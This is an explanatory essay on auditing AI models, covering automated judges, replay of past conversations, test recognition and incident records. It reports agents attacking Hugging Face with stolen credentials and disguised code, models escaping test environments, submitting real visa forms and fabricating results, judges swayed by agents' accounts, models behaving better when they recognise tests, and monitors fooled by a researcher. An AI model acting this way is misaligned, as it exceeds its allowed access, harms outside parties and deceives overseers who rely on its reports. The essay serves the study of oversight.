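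When a program can check the results, running a hundred times as many tests gives a hundred times as many chances to find a real flaw, with almost no extra reading for people. This probably explains much of why automated testing has been so productive in security. But auditing agents like Petri are most needed for behaviours that a program can't check for, such as flattery, misleading summaries or a subtle loyalty to one country.

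A check can also cover less than the developer cares about. The secret string shows that the agent got in, but not whether it damaged anything on the way. A program that looks for refunds above 100 would miss three refunds of 90 for the same order, unless someone had thought to make it add them together.

### The cost of reading one incident

Judging becomes harder when the records are long and one event involves many agents. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately on a cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices trying to work out what had happened.

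They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. This was too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The computing credits were worth about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings.

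METR lists several errors that took the researchers some time to notice. One agent left a large amount of data out of a figure. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers tried to check samples by hand, but short extracts made little sense without the pages around them. They believe a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that no human team could have done the work in the time available.

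Anthropic faced a larger version of this problem in its own investigation. It first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for signs that Claude had reached the internet. The agent found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for simple signs such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The two steps found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity.

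Reviewing 9.2 million transcripts at $300 each would have cost almost $3 billion, so Anthropic's transcripts must have been much shorter on average or its review much less intensive. A cheap first scan makes very large collections manageable, but it works only for failures that leave a recognisable trace, such as the addresses recorded when a model accesses the internet. It doesn't work when a model talks a customer out of a valid refund, because the transcript contains only ordinary sentences.

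### Whether related auditors share blind spots

Companies often use their own models to audit their own models. Critics worry that an auditor trained on similar data and by similar methods will miss the same things as its target. For instance, if a company's models all treat a false medical claim as true, a judge from that company would mark it correct. The worry is reasonable, but much of the evidence concerns slightly different problems.

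One of these is favouritism. Anthropic checks whether its models grade transcripts more leniently when told that Claude wrote them. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more lenient, the first Claude model since Opus 4.7 to show this bias. The check measures only the response to a label, so it wouldn't detect a judge that ignores the label but shares the target's mistaken beliefs.

METR's investigation gives stronger evidence of a weakness in a related judge. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first account might have overstated the concern because the other agents on the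 message board had approved the action.

GPT-5.6 Sol was a close relative of its targets, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were running the same model. METR couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had been deliberately misleading, though the researchers noticed no specific case. But the relationship may not have caused its leniency, since a model from another company might have accepted the agents' explanations just as readily.

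Anthropic found a similar weakness when it ran its newer monitors on the records of its incidents. The monitors that read the models' reasoning would have caught every incident except the one involving Mythos 5, because they accepted that model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably. A plausible explanation for both companies' results is that language models give too much weight to a confident account of events, whoever wrote it. If so, a judge from another company would offer less protection than a judge that saw only the actions and their consequences.

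Unrelated auditors also miss things. In AuditBench, a Claude model investigated models built on Meta's Llama and failed in most of the runs that used plain chat. Petri 2.0 uses auditors from two companies and judges from three, which protects against favouritism by any one company's models. It protects less against errors that all the models make, just as several versions of the same flight software tended to fail on the same inputs.

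A direct test would have judges from several companies label the same transcripts from several companies' models, then compare their labels with those of people who had read the transcripts carefully. If each judge missed more failures by models from its own company than by other models, even without knowing which model produced each transcript, that would be evidence of shared blind spots. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether models favour others from the same company. In their first experiment, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the transcripts. The researchers suspected that a different prompt would have changed this, but they kept METR's original wording so that their results could be compared with METR's.

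## When test conditions differ from real use

Even a perfect judge can grade only the conversations it receives. If these differ from real conversations in a way that changes the model's behaviour, the developer measures the wrong behaviour, and more tests of the same kind don't correct the error.

Suppose the refund agent fails in 5% of real conversations but in only 2% of the kind that the suite contains. The typical error (RMSE) of an estimate from n tests is then

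sqrt(0.03^2 + 0.02 × 0.98/n).

Increasing the number of tests from 3,000 to 300,000 reduces the error only from 3.01 to 3.00 percentage points. Similarly, no number of tests will reveal a new kind of failure if it never occurs under test conditions.

A mismatch between testing and real use can arise in three ways. Customers may raise subjects that the suite leaves out. The setting may differ, for example because the tests use a fake order database, shorter conversations or a different system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). Or the model may recognise the test and behave better than it would with a real customer.

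### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI tries to avoid all three problems by replaying past conversations with a new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent traffic, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit that searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the list.
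4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare.

They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although the forecasts included a change they made to the method after the release. They compared replay with two simpler forecasts. One extrapolated from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The table shows how often replay came closer to the real rate.

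| Compared with | All kinds of misbehaviour | Real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | Real rate changed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging Prompts | 6 of 9 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| Assuming no change | 11 of 20 | 8 of 11 | 3 of 9 |

Over all 20 kinds, replay was not significantly better than assuming no change. Its 8 wins out of 11 are also less impressive than they look, because assuming no change must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in those cases, and a developer can't tell beforehand which rates will change. But assuming no change never gives a developer any warning that a new model will be worse. Across the releases, replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes. Challenging Prompts correctly predicted 7, about as many as expected by chance.

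Comparing the forecast with the measured rate can't reveal the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half the lies in both replayed and real conversations, the forecast can match the measured rate even though both are half the true rate.

### The effect of topics and settings

Williams and colleagues also worked out how much of the error came from using old conversations and how much from the setting. They replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which removes any difference in what users asked, and split the error into two factors:

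forecast / real rate = (forecast / rate on own conversations) × (rate on own conversations / real rate).

Old conversations account for the left factor, and the setting accounts for the right one. The two factors can partly cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that both were close to 1.

With a perfectly realistic setting, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. The largest actual error was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. The setting must therefore have contributed a factor of at least 8 (21/2.5). Williams and colleagues suspect that their system generated replies somewhat differently from the live product, and say they have since fixed this.

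Replay was better at discovering calculator hacking than at measuring it. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers later audited a replay for that model and found that the audit would have exposed the problem before release. Calculator hacking is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one, so this result provides little evidence about rarer ones.

Even old conversations from another source can be useful. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on these were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI traffic. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, present such public data as a way for governments and independent researchers to test models under realistic conditions. For everyday failures, old but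 real conversations may well be a better guide than new handwritten prompts, since the benchmark prompts in Kaur's comparison differed so much from real queries.

Settings are harder to reproduce when the model acts as an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change things outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent, so Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. The imitating model had the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

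A judge based on GPT-5.4 then had to pick the real continuation from a pair containing one real and one simulated. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A stronger model might still distinguish them. The original conversation also helps less when the new model acts very differently from the old one, which may well be how a new kind of failure begins.

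### When the model recognises a test

Williams and colleagues measured test recognition in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend), and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how others oversee its work.

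| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against the developer) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (fixing software bugs) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

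Some tests remain valid even when a model can recognise them as tests. The classifier relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, and a model that recognises a mathematics exam must still solve the problems. The risk of misleading results is greatest in tests where a model could score better just by changing its behaviour.

The Decoder reports an experiment in which awareness of being tested changed a model's behaviour. The model took more covert actions when researchers removed this awareness from its reasoning, and fewer when they added it. The effect may be widespread, since cheema reports signs of test awareness in up to 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2.

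To see how much this could hide, suppose a model recognises a share a of the tests and never misbehaves in those. If it misbehaves at a rate m in the others, the suite will show a rate of

(1 − a) × m.

If a model recognises 43% of its tests and never fails those, its true failure rate is 1.75 times the measured one. If it recognises 99%, the true rate is 100 times the measured one. In that case, if 3,000 tests produce no failures, only 30 of them are informative, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 10%. This calculation can overstate the gap, because recognising a test often makes no difference to what a model does. It can also understate the gap, because it assumes that the model is no better at recognising the scenarios in which it would otherwise misbehave.

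Testers also can't directly observe whether a model recognises a test. They usually count how often it mentions being tested, which leaves out any recognition it doesn't put into words. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo cautioned that the lower figure isn't clearly an improvement. The figure would fall whether the newer model noticed fewer tests or noticed just as many and mentioned them less.

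Models can also mistake real use for a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and these seem to come largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. This mistake could cause serious harm if a model takes more risks when it believes nothing is real. For example, during its real break-in, Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation.

### Making audits more realistic

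In Petri 2.0, Anthropic tried to make the tool's invented scenarios harder to recognise as tests. It added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages before the target sees it and sends it back for rewriting if it seems implausible. Researchers also revised the seed instructions by hand, adding specific names and places, removing wording that suggested nobody was watching, and moving opportunities for misbehaviour to later in the conversation.

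The new seeds alone reduced the rate at which Claude models said they were being tested by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so using both would lower a rate of 40% to about 21%. Anthropic has no firm evidence on how much the changes reduce the rate at which models recognise a test without saying so.

For most models, misbehaviour stayed about the same as test awareness fell. This is mildly reassuring, because we would expect misbehaviour to rise if awareness had been holding back a lot of it. But awareness fell by only about half, and the changes to the tests could have masked an increase. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because they overlooked opportunities that the researchers had buried among mundane details. Making a test realistic enough to go unrecognised may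 therefore also make it too subtle to provoke the behaviour it is meant to detect.

Some clues that a scenario is a test can't be removed. A scenario that tests for abuse of power must give the model unusual power, and one that tests for leaks must give it something sensitive to leak. Anthropic distinguishes these from avoidable clues, such as implausible users and inconsistent tool responses.

Petri 3.0 has an add-on called Dish, which can run an audit with a model's real system prompt and the real software that surrounds the model in use. Anthropic calls these audits far more realistic, but its announcement includes no measurement of the effect. Dish should remove differences between tests and real use that come from the system prompt and software, but the auditor still invents the customer and the events.

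### What past conversations leave out

Replaying past traffic avoids the need to invent customers, but it covers only what earlier users did with earlier models. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and weighting the results to correct for it, as in importance sampling. They acknowledge that this wouldn't help if a new model had abilities or tools that none of the old conversations would lead it to use. For example, if the refund agent gains the power to change delivery addresses, last month's conversations will contain few attempts to misuse it.

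Attackers are also likely to be underrepresented. Someone who wants an improper refund watches how the agent responds and changes tactics, but a replay keeps the earlier messages fixed and generates one new reply. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. That may hold for ordinary users but not for a determined attacker, whose later messages depend on the new model's weaknesses.

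Their main data also exclude business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software that uses OpenAI's models. Much of the riskiest use may fall into these excluded categories. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that developers had released hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026. Half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments, and most of those could, for example, browse the web or control a computer.

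Some failures will therefore appear only after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using a reasoning model to find them from users' responses. If a customer writes "that isn't what I asked for", the earlier reply is worth checking. This works only when the user notices the failure. If the refund agent talks a customer out of a valid claim, the customer may not realise it and may even thank the agent.

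### Incidents that began as tests

Several of the best-documented failures of 2026 happened during testing, when a supposedly artificial setting turned out to be connected to the real world. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts one that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed.

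A test could have shown this tendency only if the practice form had failed to load and the agent had been able to reach a convincing imitation of the live site. A suite in which every tool works would miss it. Replaying agents' sessions might do better, because the simulated tools can reproduce failures from the original session. Williams and colleagues say that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.

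OpenAI reported a similar mistake in cybersecurity exercises run by an outside company, Irregular. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup error gave them access. In one exercise, the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real domain. The four break-ins by Claude models had much the same cause.

Repeating the same exercises in a properly sealed environment would not have revealed the harm, because it contains no real organisation to attack. The developer would have needed a simulation with a realistic target outside the permitted systems, much like the one Anthropic built afterwards. Replaying ordinary chatbot conversations would almost certainly not have helped, since users seldom ask a chatbot to break into a network under mistaken instructions.

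These cases also weaken the idea that testing comes before the danger, because a test that gives a capable agent tools and a network connection is already a kind of real use. A January 2025 article in METR's *Updates* argues that pre-deployment testing is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk, since models can be dangerous before the public has access to them.

### Whether the record understates the risk

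Because tests can miss so much, past incidents are also important evidence. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents involving major developers' agents. Some agents acted against their users' wishes, while others escaped from test environments or fabricated results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically. It also wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with enough access to run the models and analyse their training data.

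METR has since published a proposal for better informing the public about loss-of-control risks, which arise when AI systems act beyond their developers' control. Any assessment of these risks has to consider whether a developer's record of misbehaviour is complete, and there is good reason to doubt that it is. Matias and Zhang write that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. US officials now require developers to disclose incidents immediately, according to Hoefer, but developers can't disclose incidents they haven't noticed.

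Two independent searches of the same records could give an estimate of what is missing. Suppose the developer's monitors find 40 incidents, an outside team finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The outside team found half of the developer's incidents, so its 30 are probably about half of the total:

total ≈ 40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

The two lists contain 50 different incidents, which leaves about 10 that neither search found. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. If both searches look for the same traces, such as web addresses, they will tend to find the same incidents and the estimate will be too low.

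Another check is to imitate misbehaviour and see whether the monitors detect it. A METR researcher spent three weeks doing this inside Anthropic, in the role of an AI model. METR (2026) reports that the researcher disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort, but that monitors with access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concludes that current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat, which makes it less likely that the record omits large amounts of deliberate sabotage. This conclusion depends on models continuing to write out their plans where a monitor can read them.

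A complete record could still understate the risk. The visa applications did no apparent harm because they were incomplete and the department didn't process them, but the same tendency could do much more damage with a form that takes effect at once. Judging such cases only by the harm they caused would make them look trivial, so an assessor should also record what the model tried to do and what stopped it. The assessor also needs to know the total number of agent sessions, since 44 incidents in 10,000 sessions would be a far higher rate than 44 in 10 billion. Neither rate would apply to a new model with access to more systems.
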